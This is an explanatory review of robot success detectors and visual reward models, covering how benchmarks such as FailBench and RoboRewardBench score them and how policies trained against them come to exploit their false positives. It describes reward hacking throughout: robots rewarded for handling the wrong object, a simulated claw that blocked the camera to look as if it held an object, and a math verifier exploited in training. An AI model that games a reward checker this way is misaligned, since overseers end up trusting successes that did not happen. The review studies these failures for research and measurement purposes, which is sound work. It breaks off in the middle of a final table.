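# Offline accuracy of success detectors and how far a policy can exploit them

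## What is a success detector, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A success detector is a model that classifies a recorded attempt at a task as a success or failure, given the task instruction. In robotics, it is now often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. Robotics labs want these models because one experiment can produce thousands of attempts, and having people watch them all costs too much. Researchers test a detector on a fixed set of recordings whose outcomes they already know, and many then use its outputs to train a robot. Training changes how the robot behaves, so new recordings may stop resembling the ones in the test. A high test score therefore doesn't establish how accurate the detector will be once a robot is learning from it.

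### A robot and a drawer

A robot arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and its instruction is "open the middle drawer". The robot chooses its actions using a learned rule called a policy, and each complete, recorded attempt is called a rollout. In most rollouts from a half-trained policy, the arm misses the handle or barely moves anything. In some it opens the middle drawer, and in others it pulls the upper drawer further out and leaves the middle one shut. This last case is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name and fails the requested task.

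Ground truth is the real outcome of a rollout, established independently of the detector. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built this drawer scene in simulation and took the ground truth from the simulator's record of joints and contacts. A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer opened at least 54 mm, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. People chose these thresholds, and a middle drawer pulled out 50 mm counts as a failure only because the cutoff is 54 mm. A physical robot has no simulator record, so the outcome has to come from a separate instrument or a person watching the video.

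The success detector receives only frames from the video and the instruction, and it returns a yes or no, a probability, or a grade. A threshold turns a probability into a verdict (for example, accept above 0.5 and reject below). A detector whose output serves as the reward in training is called a visual reward model, a term that also covers models that score partial progress.

Other monitors use the policy's internal signals instead of the finished recording. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that such a monitor depends on one policy and its architecture, whereas a detector that uses the recording can in principle serve any robot.

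### Four uses of a verdict

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, researchers now use a success detector's verdict as a reward, a filter for training data, a score for comparing policies, or a signal to stop or retry. They observe that people typically treat the verdict as ground truth in all four uses. These uses differ a good deal in optimization pressure, meaning how far selection or training has moved the policy toward high detector scores.

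Using a detector as a reward puts the most pressure on it. Reinforcement learning runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts it so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more frequent. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts rollouts in which the upper drawer opens. Each one earns the same reward as a success, so the next version of the policy produces more of them, and those are rewarded too. A KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions) subtracts more from the reward the further the policy departs from its initial version, which limits how far training will change the policy for a higher score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 such models, concludes that a reward model needs higher fidelity for uses that put more pressure on it. It recommends leaving full policy optimization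 until a model has passed less demanding tests.

Filtering keeps the rollouts that the detector accepts and trains the policy to imitate them. A single pass puts moderate pressure on the detector. Wrong-object rollouts can make up a larger share of the training data than of the original pool, but the filter can only select behaviour already in that pool. Liang and colleagues argue that filtering only requires the detector to rank whole rollouts correctly, which seems fair for a single pass. If a laboratory repeatedly filters, retrains and collects new rollouts, the process is close to reinforcement learning, and errors from one round can carry over into the next.

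Comparing two finished policies puts no optimisation pressure on the detector, but a policy that fails in ways the detector misses will still look better than it is. Keeping the best-scoring of many policies or training checkpoints does apply pressure, because it favours those the detector scores too highly. Using the detector to decide when a robot should stop or retry doesn't change the policy, but it does select among outcomes, because the robot stops at the first attempt the detector accepts, even if that attempt failed.

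### From success classifiers to general reward models

Researchers have worried about exploitation for about as long as they have used learned success detectors as rewards for neural-network policies. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) noted that a reward is hard to write by hand when a robot has only camera images. A user can instead supply examples of the finished task, train a classifier to distinguish them from other states, and reward the robot for states it classifies as successes. The researchers warned that a learning agent can exploit the classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward.

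Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier during learning, using the current policy's states as negative examples. They compared it with a classifier trained once, beforehand, on success states and states from a random policy. In a simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Its average final distance from the goal was 2.71 with the fixed classifier, 0.64 with VICE, and 1.61 with a true signal of whether it had reached the goal region. This only suggests that the policy exploited the fixed classifier, because the study measured final distance and did not count false positives. The fixed classifier may have failed to guide the robot for other reasons.

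A year later, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained the mechanism in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The policy reaches states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier wrongly labels them as successes. Training steers the policy toward states that the classifier rates as likely successes, so false positives draw it toward failure, while missed successes only reduce its reward. They therefore had the robot ask a person during training to label the states that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, about 25 to 75 of them in a real-robot run. Asking about the states on which the classifier was most uncertain worked less well.

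Both projects built a classifier for each task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering. The model gets a short clip and a question of the form "Did the robot successfully…?", and answers yes or no. They fine-tuned one VLM, Flamingo, on human-labeled clips from three domains: a simulated household, a real arm handling gears, and first-person video of people. The VLM's advantage was in generalization. On household tasks absent from the training data, it reached 59.3% balanced accuracy, while a purpose-built detector fell to chance (50%). Du and colleagues also used the detector to filter gear demonstrations, and policies that imitated only the accepted ones succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the task. They did not use it as a reward for reinforcement learning, and they wrote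 that anyone who wanted to should first study the effects of its false positives and false negatives.

Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, repeated the idea with an open model and found that a handful of trajectories were enough to train an accurate detector for one environment, but that transfer to another was hard. Models from 2026 aim to cover many robots and tasks at once. For example, RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades a finished rollout from 1 to 5, and Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) outputs progress, success and a preference between two rollouts.

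### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose that the drawer policy makes 1,000 attempts and a detector judges them all. The counts here are invented.

| Real outcome | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong-object failure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other failure | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| All rollouts | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of successes that the detector accepts (160 of 200, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts (80 of 800, or 10%). Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded (160 of 240, or 67%). Because failures outnumber successes four to one, a third of the accepted rollouts are failures, even though the detector accepts only a tenth of all failures. A robot that retried until the detector accepted would therefore end in failure one time in three, if its attempts are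 independent.

Plain accuracy is 88% in this example, but a detector that rejected everything would reach 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of failures rejected, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. It removes the advantage of rejecting everything, since a detector that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores behind the verdicts. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure, 160,000 in this case, in which the success has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a model with a high AUROC can still accept many failures at the threshold used in practice.

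A detector's false-positive rate depends on which rollouts it is measured over. In the table, the rate is 10% over all failures, 60% over wrong-object failures, and about 3% over the rest. If training turned all 700 other failures into successes and left the wrong-object failures unchanged, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 60% with no change to the detector.

What such a climb costs depends on how many failures are left. Accepted failures per attempt are the share of all rollouts that fail and are nonetheless accepted, 80 of 1,000 or 8% in the table, and they obey a simple identity:

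accepted failures per attempt = failure rate × false-positive rate

In the table this is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After the imagined training it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so accepted failures are rarer even though the detector now accepts most failures.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated task of placing a cube in a tray. The policy was trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, and a fixed VLM judged the rollouts without influencing the training. Hovers, failures in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor, made up 15.9% of attempts without training and 1.8% with it. The VLM accepted 31.1% of hovers without training and 50.0% with it, yet accepted hovers fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. The paper uses the term "coverage shift" for the change in the failures that reach a fixed detector.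 It also notes that the identity holds within one set of rollouts, and that multiplying rates averaged over several training runs need not give the average of the products.

The two figures are not interchangeable. The rate per attempt shows how many bad rollouts will end up in a training set, while the false-positive rate on the remaining failures shows how reliably the detector catches them.

### Exploitability

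Exploitability is how much optimizing against a detector increases accepted failures (failed attempts that the detector labels as successes), compared with the same optimization against ground truth. Measuring it requires two training runs, or preferably two groups of runs, with the same initial policy, training method and budget. The first run uses the detector's output as the reward. The second uses ground truth, and the detector's labels are recorded but not used for training. Suppose accepted failures start at 8% of attempts, then fall to 6% in the first run and 2% in the second. The detector's exploitability is then 4 percentage points, although comparing the first policy before and after training would show only a 2-point improvement.

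The literature has no settled term for exploiting a success detector. Singh and colleagues call it classifier exploitation, but the more common term is reward hacking, which papers define in different ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) says it occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is so strict that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and says hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

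Papers also differ on when and where a problem counts as reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts several mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward to tampering with the environment a test runs in. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for behaviour in training and "specification gaming" for similar behaviour after deployment.

Which cases count as exploitation depends on the definition. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, training on a learned reward increased both task success and wrong-object failures. If task success is the true reward, the policy improved, so no hacking occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard. A measure based on failures that the detector accepts as successes can still capture the harm.

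Under any of these definitions, a policy can come to exploit a detector if some failures score well and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The policy need not intend anything or represent the detector. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 case in which people served as the detector, judging a simulated claw's attempts to grasp objects on a screen from a single camera angle. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

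## How are success detectors scored today, and what do the scores leave out?

A detector's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled recordings, depends partly on which robots made the recordings, who labelled them and where the failures came from. The failures are the most important part to examine, because every false positive is a failure that the detector marked as a success.

### How recordings get their labels

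Most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which a person teleoperates the arm through the task and usually succeeds. Others are rollouts that a laboratory recorded while evaluating a policy. The label of success or failure comes from the operator, from a rule in the simulator, or from someone who watches the video later.

A yes-or-no benchmark then has to sort these labels into successes and failures. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench from recordings and labels in 14 public sources. In one source, RH20T, operators rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and FailBench counts 0 and 1 as failures and everything else as success. FailBench leaves out the middle category of "suboptimal" rollouts in another source, ArmnetBench, and clips that other sources mark as partial progress or near completion. This makes the labels cleaner but removes many near-misses, which are arguably what a half-trained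 policy produces most. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

Simulator labels can be wrong too, so a detector that disagrees with one isn't always at fault. The program that assigns the labels can read every object's true position, but people write its success rules. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited these rules for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks. A language-model agent compared each rule with the task's instruction, proposed situations where the two would disagree, and built them in the simulator. A second model, which never saw the code, judged the resulting pictures. The audit found 61 defects, 40 of which let an incomplete attempt pass. One rule counted an object as placed on a stand once the gripper had received the command to open, so an episode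 ended in success with a computer mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. Repairing the rules changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a released policy's rollouts. FailBench's simulated recordings come from other simulators, so these particular defects don't affect it.

### Where the failures come from

Public data contains fewer failures than successes, so benchmark builders often make their own failures. They can have a person control the robot arm and make a mistake on purpose, edit a successful trajectory so that the arm ends at the wrong object or in the wrong place, or cut off a successful video before the task is finished. They can also keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to "clean the pot on the stove".

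These methods are cheap and the label comes with the method. The worry, as Navasardyan and colleagues put it, is that the procedure can leave a visible trace, and a detector can then score well by recognizing the trace. A clipped video might stop in mid-motion, for example, while a real failed attempt usually runs to its end. They therefore built FailBench mainly from natural failures, which happened without anyone arranging them. Adding up their counts by source gives this breakdown:

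| How the failure arose | Sources | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| A learned policy failed on its own | 6 | 637 |
| A person driving the arm failed by accident | 2 | 211 |
| Someone staged it | 3 | 168 |
| Constructed after the recording | 2 | 100 |
| Undocumented | 1 | 60 |
| All | 14 | 1,176 |

Nearly three quarters of the failures in FailBench are natural, but only a little over half of all the failures certainly came from a learned policy. None of the source descriptions mentions a policy trained against a detector's verdicts. FailBench therefore measures how well detectors judge ordinary failures, not failures that earlier verdicts helped to select.

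### What FailBench found

FailBench, released in September 2026, contains 2,197 attempts, all by robot arms with two-finger grippers working at a table. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on it: six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work, and five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures. The headline score is balanced accuracy averaged over 13 of the 14 sources, excluding one because it contains only failures.

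The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Gemini's 0.77 is an average, and it doesn't show that its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source.

The hardest source was REASSEMBLE, in which people use a robot arm to assemble and take apart small parts on a standard board. No detector exceeded 0.60 there in the main comparison, and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The researchers think this is because detectors can follow which object moved but can't tell whether two parts made contact. Whether a peg is fully seated may depend on a few dozen pixels. To test this, they had a model pick out the part of the image that shows whether the task succeeded, and cropped the video to it. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, but its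 assembly score only reached 0.591, up from 0.567. The best assembly score among the variants they tried was 0.652, from Gemma with everything outside the chosen region blacked out. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors also helped little, scoring 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly.

The fine-tuned specialists did worse than the general models they started from, when both received the same prompts and inputs:

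| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of these gaps are too small to mean anything by themselves, but Guardian's hides a larger difference between sources. Two of FailBench's sources come from Guardian's own developers. On one of them, a set of edited demonstrations, Guardian scored 0.85 and its base model 0.56. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.596, below the base model's 0.639. Guardian had learned something specific to its developers' data, though not necessarily traces of the editing, because it also beat its base model on their other source, where the failures are natural.

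RoboFAC-7B shows that a weak detector can have a high published score. Its published plain accuracy is 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same dataset, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

Checking a detector on one or two datasets can mislead even when the classes are balanced. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested GPT-4o on labelled videos from a simulator and a real-robot dataset, found very few false positives, and then used it to judge videos generated by a learned world model. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the real-robot data was 0.89. The same model scored between 0.54 and 0.85 across FailBench's sources.

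FailBench's abstract also reports a systematic bias toward answering "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. This would be the most important finding for anyone planning to use a detector as a reward, but it's the least well supported. It rests on an informal reading of some of the mistakes, mostly those of Gemma-4-31B, whose written reasoning was available, and FailBench states that this part of the analysis isn't statistically supported. In one case, the model's reasoning left open whether a toy was in the drawer or only at its opening, and the model answered "success". In another, it gave the same answer when one camera seemed to show grapes in the gripper but two others showed them still on the table. FailBench did measure the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so the mistakes don't come from reasoning too briefly about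 hard cases.

### Models that FailBench did not test

The 13 detectors don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, any version of Gemini 4, or Google's dedicated robotics models. Google DeepMind (2026) published success-detection results for one of these robotics models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, in April. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a successor that works on raw video instead of still images so that it can catch slips and spills partway through a task.

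Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several newer models on recordings from two datasets that FailBench also draws on. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% balanced accuracy on 268 ArmnetBench rollouts. FailBench's best detector scored 78% on ArmnetBench, but its sample covered only one policy, while Chen's covered seven. On 459 rollouts from a wider range of laboratories and robots, GPT-6 Astra dropped to 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 to 73.9%, and no model in the comparison scored above 79.4%. The frontier models saw only four frames from a single camera, so they could probably do better with full video. Even so, a detector's high accuracy on one robot platform may not carry over to others.

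### RoboRewardBench

Many visual reward models return a grade instead of a yes or no, and the usual test for them is RoboRewardBench. Lee and colleagues built it from 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot. A grade of 1 means the final state shows no relevant change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means every requirement is satisfied. A person checked each label against the video, and the researchers discarded the ones that didn't match. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one, so lower is better.

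In the original comparison of 22 models, from January 2026, the researchers' own RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Here too, errors varied widely between subsets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one subset and 1.366 on another.

Those scores are now out of date. *FLORA* (October 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an error of 0.554 and its own Flora-Rewarder 0.40. Comparing scores between papers is risky, though. *D&A* (2026), which has a model describe the video before grading it, reports 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra, worse than *FLORA*'s figure for the same model without that method. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives RoboReward 8B an error of 1.11, far from the 0.665 its developers published. Different prompts, frames or sampling could explain these gaps. Public tests may also be contaminated. *D&A* raises the suspicion, without proving it,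 that Gemini 4 Argon had trained on the test recordings released with Robometer.

RoboRewardBench also mixes natural and constructed failures, but its overall score appears to give the natural ones little weight. About a third of the recordings (1,000) come from RoboArena, where laboratories ran policies and human evaluators graded the results. The rest come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations, so every failure in that part is a demonstration with a clipped video or a changed instruction. The overall score averages over subsets of very different sizes, and the published figures imply that RoboArena counts for only about 5% of it.

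Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model with and without constructed failures. Including them cut the overall error from 1.450 to 0.845, but the error on RoboArena's natural rollouts rose slightly, from 0.797 to 0.806. They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single robot platform, are too narrow to train a general model, and that constructed failures supply the missing variety. The results could also mean that constructed failures mainly teach a model to spot other constructed failures. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because all its natural failures come from RoboArena.

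### The same video with a different instruction

A good detector should give the same verdict however the user words the task. To test this, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, wrote 21,673 new versions of the instructions for recordings from RoboRewardBench. Some versions used synonyms, others rearranged the sentence, and others described the goal instead of the action. The researchers discarded any version that at least one of three language models flagged as changing the meaning.

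The main measure is the score crossing rate, the share of recordings that get a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. When tasks were worded as goals instead of actions, the rate was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The RoboReward models did best, at 9% and 11%, but they had the advantage of training on data from the same sources and made by the same procedure. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

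A crossing is counted when any two of several wordings get contradictory grades, so these rates overstate how often a single rewording changes the verdict. A single rewording changed Flash-Lite's verdict 26% of the time. But consistency across wordings was separate from accuracy. Flash-Lite and Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error (0.970) on these goal-style instructions. When Jeung and colleagues had each model choose the best of 20 recordings, Sonnet's choices averaged a true grade of 3.98 and Flash-Lite's averaged 3.22, hardly better than the 3.16 for random choices.

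The crossing rate doesn't show which of the contradictory grades is wrong, so it can't be converted into a false-positive rate. But it does mean a false-positive rate measured with a benchmark's wording may not hold for the wording a laboratory uses in training.

### What the metrics cannot see

Value-order correlation is the metric least related to false positives. It measures how consistently a model's frame-by-frame estimates of progress rise during a video. Researchers calculate it on successful videos, where progress should go up. A model that ignored the images and only counted frames would get a perfect score, but it would give the same rising estimates to a failed attempt.

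This problem also occurs in practice. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary VLM on a dataset of robot failures and compared it with their own model, Robometer, which had no such fine-tuning. The VLM had the higher value-order correlation (0.727 against 0.652), but its final scores for successes and failures at the same task differed by only 0.008 on average, against 0.141 for Robometer. They also report Kendall's tau, which, unlike value-order correlation, takes failures into account. It measures how well the final scores reproduce the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. *FLORA* reports newer results in which GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tie on value-order correlation at 0.997, while GPT-6 Astra has a Kendall's tau of 0.823 and Kimi K3 has 0.635.

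Mean absolute error does include failures, but it ignores the direction of the mistakes. Imagine two detectors that each grade 100 rollouts. The first gives a 5 to ten complete failures and gets everything else right. The second gives a 4 to forty perfect successes and gets everything else right. Both have an error of 0.4. If a laboratory accepts grades of 4 and above, the first detector lets through ten failures and the second none. A similar gap shows up in practice. Fine-tuning lowered RoboReward 8B's error from its base model's 0.892 to 0.665, but when Navasardyan and colleagues tested both on 100 clips from RoboRewardBench, with the grades reduced to success or failure, each had a balanced accuracy of 0.71. (Their sample left out the clips graded 1 or 4.)

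A detector can have a good AUROC and still give poor verdicts, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. On the varied set of 459 rollouts that Chen used, Robometer had a respectable AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 59.8%. A user could move the threshold, but there is no way to know where to put it without some labelled rollouts.

Like plain accuracy, all these metrics pool many kinds of failure into one number, which hides the rare ones. For example, one of FailBench's sources contains 25 failures labelled as manipulating the wrong object. A detector could accept all 25 and lose only about one percentage point of balanced accuracy over the whole benchmark. Missing these failures could matter more than the rest of the score for a policy like the one at the drawer, which sometimes opens the wrong one. AUROC also hides rare failures, because it weights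 each type by how common it is in the test set. Scoring each type separately would reveal which ones a detector misses, but FailBench's sources don't share a set of failure categories, and FailBench leaves labelling the failures by type to future work.

### Judges of web and phone agents

Software agents that operate websites and phones also need automatic verdicts, and researchers in this area report precision more often. AgentRewardBench is a collection of web-agent runs that experts labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on 292 of these runs, 32% of which were successful. Language models that write out a judgement accepted only 35% to 65% of the true successes, and their precision was 77% to 89%, meaning that 11% to 23% of the runs they accepted had failed. A small model called Kev-4B, which outputs a probability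 directly, accepted 88% of the successes, but its precision was 65.3%.

Precision is closer to what someone filtering training data needs to know, but it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Kev-4B's figures imply that it accepted about 22% of the failures. If it judged a weaker agent that succeeded only 10% of the time, and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 31%. A precision figure from one agent therefore can't be carried over to another, or to the same agent later in training.

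*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collects 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents across 68 apps and compares six ways of using a language model as the judge.

The web-agent labels also cover harmful side effects, which the robot benchmarks mostly leave out. An agent can complete its task and still change something it shouldn't have. All the judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were poor at noticing this. The language models' F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, were 27% to 34% for side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for spotting an agent stuck in a loop. The side-effect scores are rough because only 19 runs contained side effects.

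## Do better offline scores lead to better policies?

Scoring a detector on recordings takes far less work than training a robot against it, so labs tend to choose a reward model by its offline score. Two robotics groups report that the reward model with the better offline score produced the better policy. Language-model researchers have found a weaker connection between offline score and policy quality, and in one case fine-tuning made a verifier more accurate offline but easy for a policy to exploit. The studies compared different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

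### Training robots against RoboReward

Lee and colleagues tested the connection on three simulated arm tasks from a suite called Robomimic. They fine-tuned one VLM to grade rollouts from 1 to 5, saved copies of it at several stages of its training, and added the original untuned model. They measured each copy's mean absolute error on held-out rollouts, then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning until the policy stopped improving. Lower error went with higher final success, with a correlation of r = 0.83. (A value of 1 would put every point on a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.)

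They concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings is an effective signal of how well reinforcement learning will go, but they varied only how long one model had trained. An undertrained copy probably makes most kinds of mistake more often, so copies with higher error should also produce worse policies. Two finished detectors from different laboratories can have the same average error but make different mistakes, and the experiment did not include such a pair.

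The copies also ranged from an untuned model to a fully trained one, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. First and second place in the original RoboRewardBench comparison were 0.026 apart, and the experiment doesn't show whether a gap that small matters. The text doesn't give the number of copies or a separate correlation for each task. Some of the 0.83 correlation could come from differences between tasks, if the tasks that are easiest to judge are also the easiest to learn.

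The form of the reward also mattered in the same simulations. Policies trained on the VLM's grades did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM to output only success or failure, policies trained on that output learned much more slowly.

They then moved to a real WidowX arm with two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. They compared RoboReward 8B with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, and with a person who rewarded each success. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, and 20 trials measured the result:

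| Reward used in training | Error on RoboRewardBench | Success, monkey | Success, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The two models finish in the order the benchmark predicts, but this is a single comparison, because the test included only two of the benchmark's 22 models. With only 20 trials, a gap as large as 50% against 75% would occur about 19% of the time even if RoboReward's monkey policy and the person's were equally good (Fisher's exact test). RoboReward's lead over Gemini is less likely to be chance. If those two policies were equally good, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time for the monkey and 5% for the drawer.

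These percentages account only for chance in the final trials. The paper gives one result for each reward and task, and a second training run with the same reward might have produced a different one. The person's rewards also aren't a strict upper limit, because the person gave only 0 or 1 while the models gave graded scores, from which a policy might learn faster.

Lee and colleagues show some of Gemini's mistakes on real rollouts. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to a rollout that ended with the monkey apparently still hanging above the towel. When they asked for a description of the first video, Gemini produced one in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box.

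They don't count such mistakes for either model, and they don't break down the failures in the final trials. RoboReward's monkey policy failed 10 times out of 20, but that rate doesn't show whether RoboReward would have accepted the failed attempts. If it would have rejected all 10, the policy hadn't finished learning. If it would have accepted them, training may have taught the policy to fail in a way that earns full reward.

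### Robometer and the wrong objects

Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, did count false positives during training. They first compared reward models offline, on recordings that none of the models had trained on. Robometer ranked the attempts better, with a Kendall's tau of 0.64 against 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. They then trained a Franka arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of training, it succeeded in 85% of trials with Robometer as the reward and 55% with RoboReward.

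Another task had two stages, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. Robometer's policy reached 70%, while RoboReward's stayed at the starting policy's 20%.

Each of these figures again comes from 20 trials. Two equally good policies would show a gap like the one between 85% and 55% about 8% of the time, so the bowl result is only suggestive on its own. The two models' verdicts during training are much stronger evidence. On the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success verdicts were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right.

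Liang and colleagues trace RoboReward's false positives to attempts in which the robot handled something other than the bowl, which often received the top grade. That grade also ended the attempt, so the robot was rewarded for the mistake and lost the chance to succeed. In the two-stage task, RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn had landed near the pot, and the system moved on to the lid.

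On the bowl task, 88% of RoboReward's success detections were false, but the policy trained with it still improved from 20% to 55%. A lab that saw only the improvement could easily have concluded that the reward was sound.

An offline test on the same type of robot gave little warning. On 100 labelled rollouts, RoboReward caught 69% of failures, averaged over seven tasks, and Robometer caught 77%. The order was right, but those figures don't suggest 45 false positives against none. (The offline test used a different rule for declaring failure, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

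The two rewards also differed in more than accuracy. Robometer is designed to score every frame, while RoboReward is designed to grade a finished rollout and here had to judge attempts that were still under way. A policy could learn faster from a reward that tracks progress frame by frame, even if the two models recognized success equally well.

A simulated experiment removed this difference by training three versions of Robometer with the same design. The first learned only to estimate progress, the second also learned to compare pairs of rollouts, and the third also learned from failed rollouts. Their Kendall's tau on unseen tasks was 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. Liang and colleagues trained policies from scratch against each version on two tasks, with five runs per version, and policies learned fastest from the third. On both tasks, chosen for this reason, even a bare success signal eventually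 brings a policy close to 100% success. The experiment therefore shows that better ranking speeds up learning, but it provides little evidence about tasks where a policy might settle on a failure that scores well.

Offline benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. RoboReward 8B has a lower error than RoboReward 4B on RoboRewardBench (0.67 against 0.85), but the 4B model has the higher Kendall's tau on Robometer's recordings (0.50 against 0.47). Lee and colleagues used the 8B model on their robot and Liang and colleagues used the 4B model on theirs, but neither group trained a policy against both, so we can't tell which ranking better predicts policy performance.

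Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with filtering. They used each of several methods to pick 100 clips relevant to an instruction from a pool of unlabelled recordings, then trained policies to imitate the clips. Some methods found many relevant clips, but the policies trained on them performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the many clips that showed the right task done badly, which still count as relevant.

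### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Mathematics allows a cleaner experiment, because each problem comes with a reference answer. Here a verifier acts as the success detector and decides whether a language model's answer matches the reference. Verifiers that use hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) passed every answer that the rules rejected to a second verifier, a small language model, and used the combined verdict to train another model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning.

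To improve the second verifier, they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. They expected the fine-tuned verifier to train a better policy.

The next table gives the precision and recall of the whole system, including the rules, on problems from the training dataset. The policy's score is its average on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of the run. Its average at the start was 41.0.

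| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's score | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | No |
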